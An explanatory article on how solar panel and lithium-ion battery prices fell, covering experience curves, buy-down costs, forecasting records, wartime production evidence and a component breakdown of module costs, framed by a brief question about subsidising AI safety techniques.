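# How subsidies and mass production made solar panels and batteries cheap, and whether AI safety could follow the same path

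## How far have solar and battery costs fallen?

Solar photovoltaic panels turn sunlight directly into electricity, and lithium-ion batteries store electricity in chemical form. Both were expensive at first and had narrow uses. Panels powered satellites and remote equipment, and lithium-ion batteries went into camcorders and laptops. Both are now among the cheapest energy technologies. Governments supported them with research money, guaranteed prices, sales quotas and help for factories. Economists still argue over how much of the fall in price those policies caused. One proposal in AI safety is that governments could lower the cost of safe AI techniques in the same way, until developers lose nothing by using them. Whether that is plausible depends on what happened to panels and batteries.

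### Units, prices and policy instruments

Sellers price solar panels in dollars per watt of capacity. A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device produces or uses energy, and a panel's capacity is its output in a standard test under strong light. Sellers price batteries in dollars per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage capacity. A kilowatt-hour is a unit of energy, the amount a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. At $104 per kWh, a 60 kWh electric car battery costs about $6,200. That is the price of storage the owner can fill and empty many times, not of the electricity itself, which usually costs cents per kilowatt-hour.

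Solar panels and batteries are both built from cells. Solar manufacturers wire cells together under glass to make a module, the finished panel. Battery manufacturers assemble cells into a pack, with a casing and control electronics. An installed system also needs inverters to convert the current for the grid, mounting frames or containers, cabling, labour and a grid connection. For solar, these extras now make up most of the cost. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), the annual cost report of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), puts the average installed cost of a large solar plant at $667 per kilowatt, or about 67 cents a watt. At recent Chinese export prices, the module accounts for roughly 9 to 11 cents of that. Complete grid battery systems averaged $117 per kWh in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices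 continue to fall sharply* (2025). The packs inside them averaged $70 per kWh that year.

Most of these figures are prices, which include the seller's margin, taxes and tariffs, minus any government contribution, as well as what the manufacturer spends on materials, labour, energy and machinery. Prices can rise far above manufacturing cost in a shortage and fall below it in a glut. pv magazine's *Weakening Chinese module prices trigger CPIA minimum cost guidance* (2024) describes how China's solar trade association issued minimum cost guidance in October 2024 to curb bidding below cost. The association estimated production cost at 0.701 yuan per watt, but pv magazine still reported private deals in the high 0.60s. A 10% fall in module prices could therefore mean that factories improved or that their owners lost money.

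Governments can change what buyers pay and what manufacturers earn in several ways. A feed-in tariff guarantees anyone who generates electricity from a supported source a fixed price per unit for years. A mandate requires companies to buy or sell a minimum amount of a technology, such as a quota of electric cars. In an auction, developers bid for contracts to supply power, and the lowest bids win. A production subsidy goes to the factory, as cash for each unit it makes or as cheap land, cheap credit or tax relief. A research grant pays scientists and companies to improve the technology, whether or not anyone is buying it yet. Economists call policies that create customers, such as feed-in tariffs and mandates, "demand-pull" and research funding "technology-push".

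### Solar modules since the 1970s

In the mid-1970s, a solar module cost on the order of $100 per watt in today's money. This figure is rough because the market was tiny and the data sets for those years disagree. The price fell to around $2 by 2010 and was about 11 cents in the summer of 2026, a total drop of close to a thousandfold.

Recent prices are much better documented. OPIS, a price-reporting company, publishes a weekly benchmark for modules leaving Chinese ports. In November 2023 it stood at 13 to 14 cents depending on the cell design, then a record low, according to pv magazine's *China module prices hit record lows, operating rates estimated around 60%* (2023). Two years later it was 8.8 cents, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease* (2025; TOPCon is a high-efficiency cell design). Dardour and colleagues estimate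 that module prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. They attribute this mainly to a huge expansion of Chinese factories, which pushed prices close to the cost of production. Some of the fall therefore came from shrinking profit margins, which cannot keep shrinking indefinitely.

The fall in panel prices has partly reversed. The benchmark was 10.9 cents on 28 July 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). That was about a quarter higher than the previous November, though the two assessments cover slightly different sizes of panel. China withdrew a tax rebate on exports of certain solar products in April 2026, and material costs rose, but nothing suggests that panels became harder to make. SMM's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026), a market analysis of July to September, reports that manufacturers were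 raising asking prices while weak demand kept buyers in a strong position. By 20 November export prices were falling slightly again as makers cleared less efficient stock ahead of a stricter standard, according to *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026).

These are export prices from the cheapest producer, and many buyers pay more. American buyers were paying 28 cents a watt in November 2025, according to PV Tech's *US solar module prices stabilise at US$0.28/W in November*. That was about three times the Chinese export price that month for broadly the same product, in a market protected by trade barriers.

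### Battery packs from 2010 to 2026

The standard record of battery prices is an annual survey by BloombergNEF, a research firm that has tracked pack prices since 2010. McKerracher, its head of clean transport, reports that the average price fell from $1,474 per kWh that year to $108 in 2025. The average is weighted by volume and covers batteries for cars, buses, commercial vehicles and stationary storage. Kothari explains in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that the price includes transport and tariffs as well as the cells and finished pack. A change in trade policy can therefore move the average even if nothing changes at the factories.

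The average battery pack price has risen only twice. In 2022 a spike in raw material costs lifted it by about 7%, to $151. In its 2021 survey, BloombergNEF had warned of a possible smaller rise in 2022, to $135, before prices resumed their fall, according to Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF: Average battery pack prices to drop below US$100/kWh by 2024*. Prices then fell more slowly than forecast. The average was $139 in 2023 and $115 in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025), and it had still not reached $100 when the second rise came.

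BloombergNEF reported that second rise on 1 December 2026. The average pack price went up 5% to $117, which EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) puts at 92% below the 2010 level after inflation. According to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026), prices rose 23% for stationary storage packs, barely changed for battery-electric vehicle packs, and fell in Europe.

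| Average pack price, $ per kWh | 2025, as published in 2025 | 2025, in the 2026 edition's dollars | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All packs | 108 | 111 | 117 | +5% |
| Stationary storage | 70 | 72 | 89 | +23% |
| Battery-electric vehicles | 99 | 102 | 104 | +2% |
| China | 84 | 86 | 88 | +2% |
| Europe | 131 | 135 | 130 | −4% |
| North America | 121 | 125 | 145 | +16% |

The first column comes from BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), with the European and North American figures calculated from its stated premiums over China. Joule Post calculated most of the second column from the published percentage changes. The columns differ for the same packs in the same year because BloombergNEF uses constant dollars. As 陆 (2026) explains in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, each edition converts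 the whole series into the money of its own year, so inflation turns last year's $108 into $111. Comparing the new $117 with the old $108 gives a rise of 8% instead of 5%, and the same mistake turns the 23% rise for storage into 27%.

The causes differ by region. In China, demand for grid storage exceeded expectations and tightened the supply of lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, the cheapest common type, and materials became more expensive. The Chinese government also changed its taxes. According to 陆, the export rebate on batteries went from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and ends in January 2027, and a new consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries began at 2% in September 2026 and doubles a year later. In North America, tariffs and the expense of building local factories account for the 16% rise. European buyers avoided the increase because suppliers competed hard there and they could still import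 cheap Chinese batteries.

Few items on that list concern the cost of making a battery with a given technology. Taxes, tariffs and a temporary shortage of cells can all raise prices while manufacturing keeps improving, and BloombergNEF expects the average price to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, who leads its battery research, told Kothari that prices had peaked early in 2026 and were already falling. She may well be right, since lithium is now far below its peak price. But BloombergNEF's December 2025 release, which announced the record low, also forecast a fall for 2026. The long-term trend has been a better guide than any one-year forecast, although it has slowed too.

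### Cheap equipment and cheap electricity

Neither dollars per watt nor dollars per kilowatt-hour of storage says what the electricity costs. For that, analysts use the levelised cost of electricity (LCOE), which is the lifetime cost of a power plant divided by its lifetime output, with both discounted:

LCOE = [sum over all years *t* of cost in year *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*] ÷ [sum over all years *t* of output in year *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*]

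Here *r* is the discount rate, in practice the return that lenders and investors require. It strongly affects the cost of solar power because a plant has no fuel bill and nearly all its spending comes at the start. IRENA's average plant costs $667 per kilowatt to build and produces an average of 16% of its rated capacity over the year, so each kilowatt yields about 1.4 megawatt-hours (1 MWh is 1,000 kWh) annually. If the plant lasts 25 years, the construction cost works out at about $30 per MWh when investors require a 4% return and about $45 when they require 8%.

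Dardour and colleagues found that the cost of installing solar fell by around 6% in 2025, but its average LCOE stayed at $44 per MWh because higher financing costs cancelled the saving. In 2024 the LCOE rose by 0.6% to $43, according to PV Tech's *IRENA: Global solar PV LCOE increases by 0.6% in 2024*. The difference between $43 and $44 is mostly inflation, since the newer report uses 2025 dollars. The cost of solar electricity fell 89% from 2010 to 2025, but it has hardly changed since 2023. Onshore wind was cheaper, at $33. Location matters as much as technology, with solar averaging $35 in India and $65 in Germany.

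Dardour and colleagues calculate that more than 90% of the large renewable projects that came online in 2025 produce power for less than the cheapest new fossil alternative. Developers presumably built where the economics looked good, so this does not mean renewables would be cheaper at 90% of all possible sites. Estimates of the cost of new gas power also vary. IRENA's May 2026 report on round-the-clock renewables put it above $100 per MWh worldwide, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). IRENA's fuller cost report two months later has new gas approaching $100 only where the fuel is expensive, as in Italy, Germany and Japan, and at $50 to $60 where it is cheap. Gas has also become less competitive for a reason unrelated to solar, because a turbine shortage, partly due to demand from data centres, roughly doubled the construction cost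 of a new American gas plant.

The larger problem is that LCOE treats every megawatt-hour as equal, regardless of when it is produced. A gas plant can run on a winter evening, but a solar plant produces in daylight and mostly in the sunnier months. Nearby solar plants produce at the same hours, so each additional panel adds power when there is already plenty. The $44 does not include the cost of the storage, backup plants and transmission lines this requires.

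IRENA uses a "firm LCOE", which PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’* describes as the cost of continuous electricity from a project that combines solar or wind with batteries. For solar with batteries in very sunny regions, this was between $54 and $82 per MWh in 2025, down from above $100 in 2020. Electricity from new coal plants in China cost $70 to $85 per MWh on the same basis. Cheaper batteries account for much of the drop in the cost of solar with batteries. The installed cost of a four-hour grid battery fell by nearly 30% in 2025, to about $140 per kWh, which is about 95% below its 2010 level.

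The range applies to high-quality sites such as deserts, where solar without batteries would also cost less than the $44 global average, so reliability adds more to the cost than the two figures suggest. IRENA's standard is 95% reliability, and other sources have to supply the remaining 5%. In northern Europe the sun can be weak for weeks in winter, and a battery sized to last one night does not cover that.

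## What is an experience curve, and does production cause costs to fall?

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries became cheaper while manufacturers made more and more of them. The experience curve, also known as Wright's law, describes this pattern as a constant percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is the total number of units ever made.

The case for subsidising purchases depends on production causing costs to fall, but the same price chart would also fit panels getting cheaper for other reasons. If making panels is what makes them cheap, a government that pays for expensive early panels lowers the price of all the later ones. If panels were going to get cheaper anyway, the government has mostly overpaid for panels it could have bought for less a few years later.

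### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described the pattern in a 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes. Costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of the number of aircraft. His finding was narrower than its later reputation suggests. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) points out that Wright's main figure was for labour, and that he found a fall of only about 5% per doubling for raw materials. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he also considered only improvements in how a factory made a fixed design. Later researchers applied his curve to whole industries, to prices as well as costs, and to products whose designs changed repeatedly.

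The formula is:

C(x) = C0 × (x/x0)^(−b)

Here C0 is the unit cost at cumulative production x0, C(x) is the unit cost at cumulative production x, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A b of 0.322 means a learning rate of 20%, and a b of 0.152 means 10%. The curve is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Engineers still use the curve for technologies at a very early stage. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies the same two equations to magnets and lasers for fusion plants.

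Under this formula, going from 1,000 total units to 2,000 cuts the cost per unit by the same percentage as going from 1 million to 2 million. Each doubling requires the industry to make as many units as it has made in its entire history, so later cuts are more expensive to achieve than early ones.

### What it costs to buy down a price

Suppose solar panels cost $4 a watt, the world has made 1 gigawatt of them (a billion watts), and panels would have to cost $1 a watt to compete with the alternative. Until then someone has to pay the difference. The buy-down cost is the total paid above the competitor's price P until the new technology matches it:

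Buy-down cost = ∫ [C(x) − P] dx, from x0 to x*, where x* = x0 × (C0/P)^(1/b)

With a 20% learning rate, the price reaches $1 after a little more than six doublings, at about 74 GW. By then buyers have spent roughly $104 billion. The alternative would have cost them $73 billion, so the buy-down cost is about $30 billion. With a 10% learning rate, the price does not reach $1 until about 9,100 GW, and the buy-down cost is $1.6 trillion, more than 50 times as much.

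| Learning rate | Competitor's price per watt | Cumulative production needed | Buy-down cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.00 | 74 GW | $30 billion |
| 20% | $0.50 | 640 GW | $146 billion |
| 15% | $1.00 | 370 GW | $109 billion |
| 10% | $1.00 | 9,100 GW | $1.6 trillion |

The bill also depends heavily on the competitor's price. If the alternative costs 50 cents instead of $1, the bill at a 20% learning rate rises almost fivefold. A subsidy programme can therefore cost more than expected when gas gets cheaper, even if panels improve exactly as planned.

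At a 20% learning rate, the final doubling before parity accounts for half of all the panels made by then but only about $4 billion of the $30 billion, because the price gap is already small. After parity, each further panel costs less than the alternative, and by about 230 GW the savings have repaid the whole $30 billion. At a 10% learning rate, repayment takes until about 27,000 GW. These figures ignore interest, which would hurt the 10% case most because its savings arrive much later. They also ignore that the people who save money may not be the people who paid.

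All of this assumes that the curve will keep the same slope and that production causes the price to fall. The first assumption is much easier to test.

### How good are the forecasts?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested forecasting rules on cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data up to some past year, then comparing it with what followed. The main alternative to Wright's law was a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year regardless of how much is produced. Another rule used only current annual production, to represent economies of scale.

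Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The economies-of-scale rule did worse over short periods, which suggests that past production provides some information beyond this year's output. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds that Wright's law has only a slight advantage over Moore's, and that their errors are usually in the same direction and of similar size.

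Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong forecasts based on Moore's law are likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so one that raises cost this year also raises expected cost in every later year. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead grows in proportion to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*, where *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimated trend, which throws the forecast off further with each year ahead.

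Farmer and Lafond tried this on more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Once they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the errors were about as large as the model predicted. At the longest horizons, real progress was slightly slower than forecast. They had dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because those showed no statistically significant improvement. Their result therefore suggests that technologies already getting cheaper will probably continue to do so, but it gives a government little help in judging whether a new technology will start getting cheaper.

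The forecast for solar modules started from a price of $0.82 a watt in 2013 and a trend of about −10% a year. It gave a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. For 2026, the formula gives a central forecast of about 22 cents a watt in 2013 money, with a 95% range from 4 cents to about $1.20. The Chinese export price in July 2026 was 10.9 cents, or roughly 8 cents in 2013 money. Prices fell considerably faster than the central forecast but stayed well within the range. This is a success for the method, though most plausible prices would have fallen within a range this wide.

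Official models did much worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined integrated assessment models, the large simulations of energy, economy and climate that inform the UN's climate panel. Nine modelling teams had reported 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over a decade, costs fall by 23% at the average projected rate and by 80% at the actual rate.

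Models overestimated solar costs partly because modellers had added limits by hand. Many models set a floor below which solar costs could never go, and actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Many also capped how fast countries could build, because a model that includes Wright's law and minimises costs over many years will otherwise project implausibly fast solar construction to lower later costs. Modellers also describe these numbers as projections under stated assumptions, so judging them as predictions is a little unfair. But they influenced what governments believed climate policy would cost, and the errors for solar were all in the same direction. Experts have also underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

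Way and colleagues tested their version of Wright's law, which includes error bands, on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water). Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. The method did less well on electrolysers because their record is short and erratic. In these tests the forecaster knows how much the world went on to build and has to predict only the cost, whereas someone working in 2010 would have had to predict both. Even so, at least one Wright's law forecast published in 2010 came far closer to the 2020 cost of solar than any official projection of the time.

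The later evidence is mixed. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement, Moore's law and Wright's law for six energy technologies, in which all the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Module prices then dropped steeply, but the average cost of solar electricity has hardly changed since 2023. Nagy and colleagues had forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kWh in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030. Electricity from large plants, which is cheaper than from household systems, averaged 4.4 cents in 2025. Even allowing for inflation, 2 cents by 2030 looks unlikely, although the outcome will probably fall within the forecast's very wide range.

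### Why a good forecast does not settle the cause

Wright's law and Moore's law forecast costs almost equally well, but they have opposite implications for policy. A subsidy that increases production lowers costs under Wright's law but has no effect on them under Moore's law, in which case it makes sense to wait.

Forecasting cost from time works about as well as forecasting it from cumulative production because most successful industries grow at a fairly steady percentage rate. Suppose cost falls over time in proportion to e^(−*mt*), for whatever reason, and cumulative production, x, grows in proportion to e^(*gt*). Eliminating *t* leaves cost proportional to x^(−*m*/*g*), which is Wright's law with b = *m*/*g*. Nagy and colleagues credit this point to an earlier researcher, Devendra Sahal, and confirmed it in their data. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the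 b they measured closely matched *m*/*g*.

Solar module costs have fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and the energy that solar panels supply grew by 44% a year for three decades. Those two rates alone imply a learning rate of about 18%, whether or not production had any effect on cost.

Including both cumulative production and a time trend in a regression rarely shows which one explains the fall in cost. Cumulative production is a running total, so a bad year barely changes it, and in a growing industry its logarithm is close to a straight line over time. The two variables therefore move almost together, and small changes in the data can shift the estimated effect from one to the other. Nagy and colleagues tried a formula that combined the two, but it forecast badly despite fitting past data well, and they left it out of their final comparison.

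The economist William Nordhaus set out a further problem. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned against building experience curves into models of climate policy. His argument needs only two equations. In the first, cost falls for two reasons, independent progress at rate *a* and learning from production:

rate of cost decline = *a* + b × *g*

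In the second, output grows partly because lower prices attract buyers:

*g* = *ε* × rate of cost decline + *d*

Here *ε* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price, and *d* is growth in demand that has nothing to do with price. An analyst who ignores *a* and credits the whole cost decline to production will measure an exponent of:

apparent b = b + *a*/*g*

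Any independent progress makes the estimate too high. Suppose the true b is 0.152, which is a 10% learning rate, while independent progress is 5% a year and output grows 30% a year. The apparent exponent is then 0.152 + 0.05/0.30, or about 0.319, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 20%. In the buy-down calculation, the total cost was $30 billion at a 20% learning rate and $1.6 trillion at 10%.

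In the extreme case, *b* and *d* are both zero, so costs fall only because of outside progress and sales grow only because prices fall. The apparent exponent is then 1/*ε*. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 3%, the analyst finds a learning rate of 21% in an industry with no learning from production. This is reverse causality, since falling panel prices raised production, but the chart looks the same as it would if production had lowered costs.

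A forecaster could use the wrong learning rate for years without noticing. In the example with a true rate of 10%, the industry's costs fall by about 9% a year, and the price goes from $4 to $1 in about 14 and a half years, at close to the 74 GW that the 20% curve predicts. The error becomes visible only when the pace of production changes. If a government bought all 74 GW in a single year, the price would fall only to about $2, because there would be no time for independent progress. If it bought nothing, independent progress alone would take about 28 years to bring the price down to $1. The subsidy still helps in this example, but much less than the 20% curve predicts, and its return depends on how much it is worth to reach the lower price sooner.

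According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, Nordhaus considered exponents between 0 and 0.5 realistic, which allows learning rates from zero to 29%. Way and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that experience does not directly cause costs to fall but moves together with things that do, such as research and general effort, and is easier to measure. They estimated that replacing fossil fuels quickly would save the world about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4%, and they reached broadly similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis with Moore's law. The objection therefore doesn't undermine their case that clean energy will be cheap, but the claim that buying early makes it cheap needs other evidence.

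### American war production, 1940 to 1945

Separating the two explanations requires an industry where output jumped for reasons unrelated to price and then did not grow smoothly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942 because the government wanted weapons for the war, and officials said openly that speed mattered more than cost. Production then levelled off and shrank before the war ended. This weakened the usual link between time and cumulative output, although the two still moved together to a considerable extent.

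Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously, even as production slowed. If only the current scale of production mattered, they should have risen again.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, some of them from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, taken from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third consists of price indices for army contracts. For each dataset, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience making that product and how much with a time trend common to all products.

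| Data | Learning rate, ignoring the time trend | Learning rate, allowing for it | Share of cost fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The learning rates in the table follow from the exponents that Lafond and colleagues estimated. Experience accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in labour hours, 40% of the fall in unit costs and a little under half of the fall in contract prices, and the time trend accounts for the rest. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the journal version, describes the two contributions as "roughly similar". Nordhaus was right that ignoring the time trend exaggerates learning, and the exaggeration was large in two of the three data sets, but experience still had an effect once the trend was included.

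The labour figures are the strongest of the three and the least relevant to solar prices. They come mostly from aircraft factories, which were improving unusually fast, and hours of labour are only part of the cost. Wartime factories also installed a lot of machinery, which reduced the hours per aeroplane but had to be paid for. In the data on full unit costs, the learning rate is only 4%. An earlier study of the Liberty cargo ships, which Lafond and colleagues cite, used better data on shipyard equipment and found that new capital explained much of what had looked like learning by workers.

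The contract-price result is fragile. In the *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”* (2021), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer allowed each category of goods to have its own time trend, and the estimated effect of experience vanished, though the margin of error was wide enough that the original estimate could still be right. The same change made almost no difference to the labour data. Results also depend on guesses about how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Lafond and colleagues consider it implausible that better guesses would raise the share of cost declines attributed to the time trend above about 70%.

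It is also unclear what the time trend represents. In the labour data it is more than 20% a year, far faster than normal progress in a peacetime economy. Some of it may come from the mobilisation itself, if factories were copying each other's methods or the government was paying for research that helped all of them. In that case demand had a larger effect than the experience share suggests. Lafond and colleagues looked for such spillovers by adding total war production to the regression, but the results were inconsistent. They also had no monthly data on research spending for individual products, so some of the effect attributed to experience may be due to research.

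For someone designing a subsidy, the main question is whether costs would have fallen without the wartime orders. It matters little whether they fell because workers got better at their jobs or because large orders persuaded owners to buy better machines, since the orders caused both. The wartime evidence on the main question is better than any ordinary regression on solar prices can provide, and it makes it hard to maintain that production simply follows falling costs and never contributes to them.

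The wartime result may not apply to solar panels. Wartime contracts usually let the government renegotiate prices afterwards based on actual production costs, so companies had limited reason to economise. Manufacturers that compete for customers have more reason to do so, and a subsidised market might therefore produce faster learning than the war did. On the other hand, a government at war can direct materials and workers to the factories it cares about, leaving less for everyone else. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* finds that total factor productivity, the output from a given combination of labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year across American manufacturing from 1941 to 1944. Manufacturing as a whole became less efficient even though individual weapons became cheaper to make. Solar subsidies are far too small to disrupt an economy that much, but the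 wartime example suggests that a programme shouldn't be judged only by the falling price of the product it supports.

The effect also varied widely between products. Prices of the army's quartermaster goods, such as clothing, rose during the war despite enormous orders. Manufacturers had long made clothes in large numbers, so these orders added relatively little to their experience. Lafond and colleagues conclude that a government should check whether a product's cost has fallen with experience in the past before paying to increase production. This advice is reasonable but least helpful for very new technologies, which have no such record and which governments are most often asked to support.

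Most wartime factories made fixed designs in large numbers, as Wright's aircraft plants had done. When an aircraft's weapons changed, separate modification centres often fitted the new ones so that the main production line could keep running. Solar manufacturers instead changed the cell itself several times, along with its materials and the machines that make it. The war data cannot show how much of that redesign came from producing more panels and how much from research that would have happened anyway.

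## What changed in solar panels to make them cheaper?

Engineers can study what happens inside the factory, which an experience curve leaves out. They list everything that determines the cost of a panel, find out how each item changed, and calculate how much each change saved. This shows which improvements a subsidy would have had to bring about, but not what would have happened without subsidies.

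### From silicon to module

Manufacturers begin with polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. They melt it and either pull one large crystal from the melt or let it set into a block of many smaller crystals. They then saw the silicon into wafers, which were about 0.18 mm thick by 2012. Sawing loses 40 to 50% of the silicon, according to *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction* (Gambhir, Gross and Green, 2014).

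To turn a wafer into a cell, manufacturers add traces of boron and phosphorus to different layers. This creates an electric field that drives electrons knocked loose by sunlight towards a metal contact. A coating on the front reduces reflection, and printed strips of silver and aluminium collect the current. To make a module, manufacturers seal the cells in plastic and add glass and a frame. A module's efficiency is the share of the light's energy it converts into electricity. Doubling efficiency halves the glass, silicon and labour needed per watt.

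### Splitting up the fall in cost

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, wrote the cost of a module as an equation and filled it in for three years. They estimate that a module cost $29.07 a watt to make in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. The equation is:

C = α/(σ × A × η × y) × [A × v × ρ × p + c × A + p0 × (K/K0)^(−b)]

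The bracket gives the cost per cell, in three parts. The first is the cost of silicon, which is the wafer's area A times the thickness of silicon used v (including sawing waste) times silicon's density ρ times its price p. The second is all other materials, such as glass and metal paste, at a cost of c per unit of wafer area. The third covers labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. It equals p0 in a factory of reference size K0 and shrinks as factory size K grows. Kavlak and colleagues set the exponent b at 0.27, so doubling the factory's size cuts this part by 17%.

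The fraction in front converts the cost per cell into dollars per watt. Here σ is the strength of standard sunlight, η is efficiency, y is yield (the share of output that is not faulty) and α is the share of the module's area that cells cover.

Because these quantities multiply one another, it is hard to say what any single change saved. Polysilicon fell from $126 to $36 per kilogram between 1980 and 2001. With everything else as it was in 1980, that would have saved about $7.80 a watt. With everything else as it was in 2001, when each watt needed far less silicon, it would have saved only $1.40. Kavlak and colleagues use a formula that falls between such extremes and makes the separate savings add up exactly to the total:

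change due to a variable = sum over the three parts of C̃ × ln(g2/g1), where C̃ = (C2 − C1)/(ln C2 − ln C1)

C1 and C2 are the cost of one part at the start and end of the period, and g2/g1 is the factor by which the variable changed that part. The price of silicon affects only the first part, which fell from $10.88 to $0.56 a watt, so C̃ is 3.48. The logarithm of 36/126 is −1.25. Multiplying the two gives a saving of about $4.36. Using unrounded inputs, Kavlak and colleagues get $4.38, which is 18% of the $24.99 fall over those years. Efficiency affects all three parts, so its contribution takes longer to work out.

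| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Non-silicon materials, per m² of wafer | $620 | $150 | $90 | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Silicon price, per kg | $126 | $36 | $26 | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Silicon used, per cm² of wafer | 0.58 g | 0.20 g | 0.09 g | 15% | 8% | 14% |
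| Wafer area | 90 cm² | 156 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Factory size, per year | 1 MW | 13 MW | 1,000 MW | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other change in factory costs (p0) | | | | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The dollar figures for non-silicon materials are calculated from the other numbers in the equation. No single improvement dominated before 2001. After that, factories grew 75-fold, and this growth became the largest source of savings.

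The last column mostly describes the years before 2001, because $25 of the $28 fall had happened by then. The later fall was smaller in dollars but still cut the remaining cost by 74%. Weighting the two periods by their proportional falls would raise the share for factory size from 11% to almost 20%, slightly more than the share for efficiency.

Some of the inputs are uncertain. The 1980 module cost is the average of two estimates, $22 and $36, and the 1980 silicon price averages sources that range from $66 to $162. The factory-size exponent is the midpoint of a range from 0.14 to 0.41, which comes from comparing a 10 MW factory with a hypothetical 100 MW one. At the ends of that range, factory size would account for 19% or 55% of the fall in cost after 2001, instead of 36%. Kavlak and colleagues tested many such changes and still found the savings spread over several variables, but the individual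 percentages are approximate.

### Research, scale or learning?

Governments can fund research or create customers, but they can't directly subsidise larger wafers or higher yields, so Kavlak and colleagues grouped the technical changes by broader cause. They attributed savings from efficiency, wafer area and silicon use to research, savings from factory size to economies of scale, and savings from yield to learning-by-doing, which they define narrowly as small improvements from repeating routine production. They split savings on non-silicon materials equally between research and scale. For the years before 2001, they treated cheaper silicon as a benefit from outside the solar industry, which then relied largely on wafers that chip makers had rejected. For the years after 2001, they attributed it to scale, because solar manufacturers had become the main buyers of silicon.

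Under this classification, research accounted for 59% of the fall in panel costs from 1980 to 2012, scale for 22% and learning-by-doing for 7%. After 2001, scale and research were about equally important.

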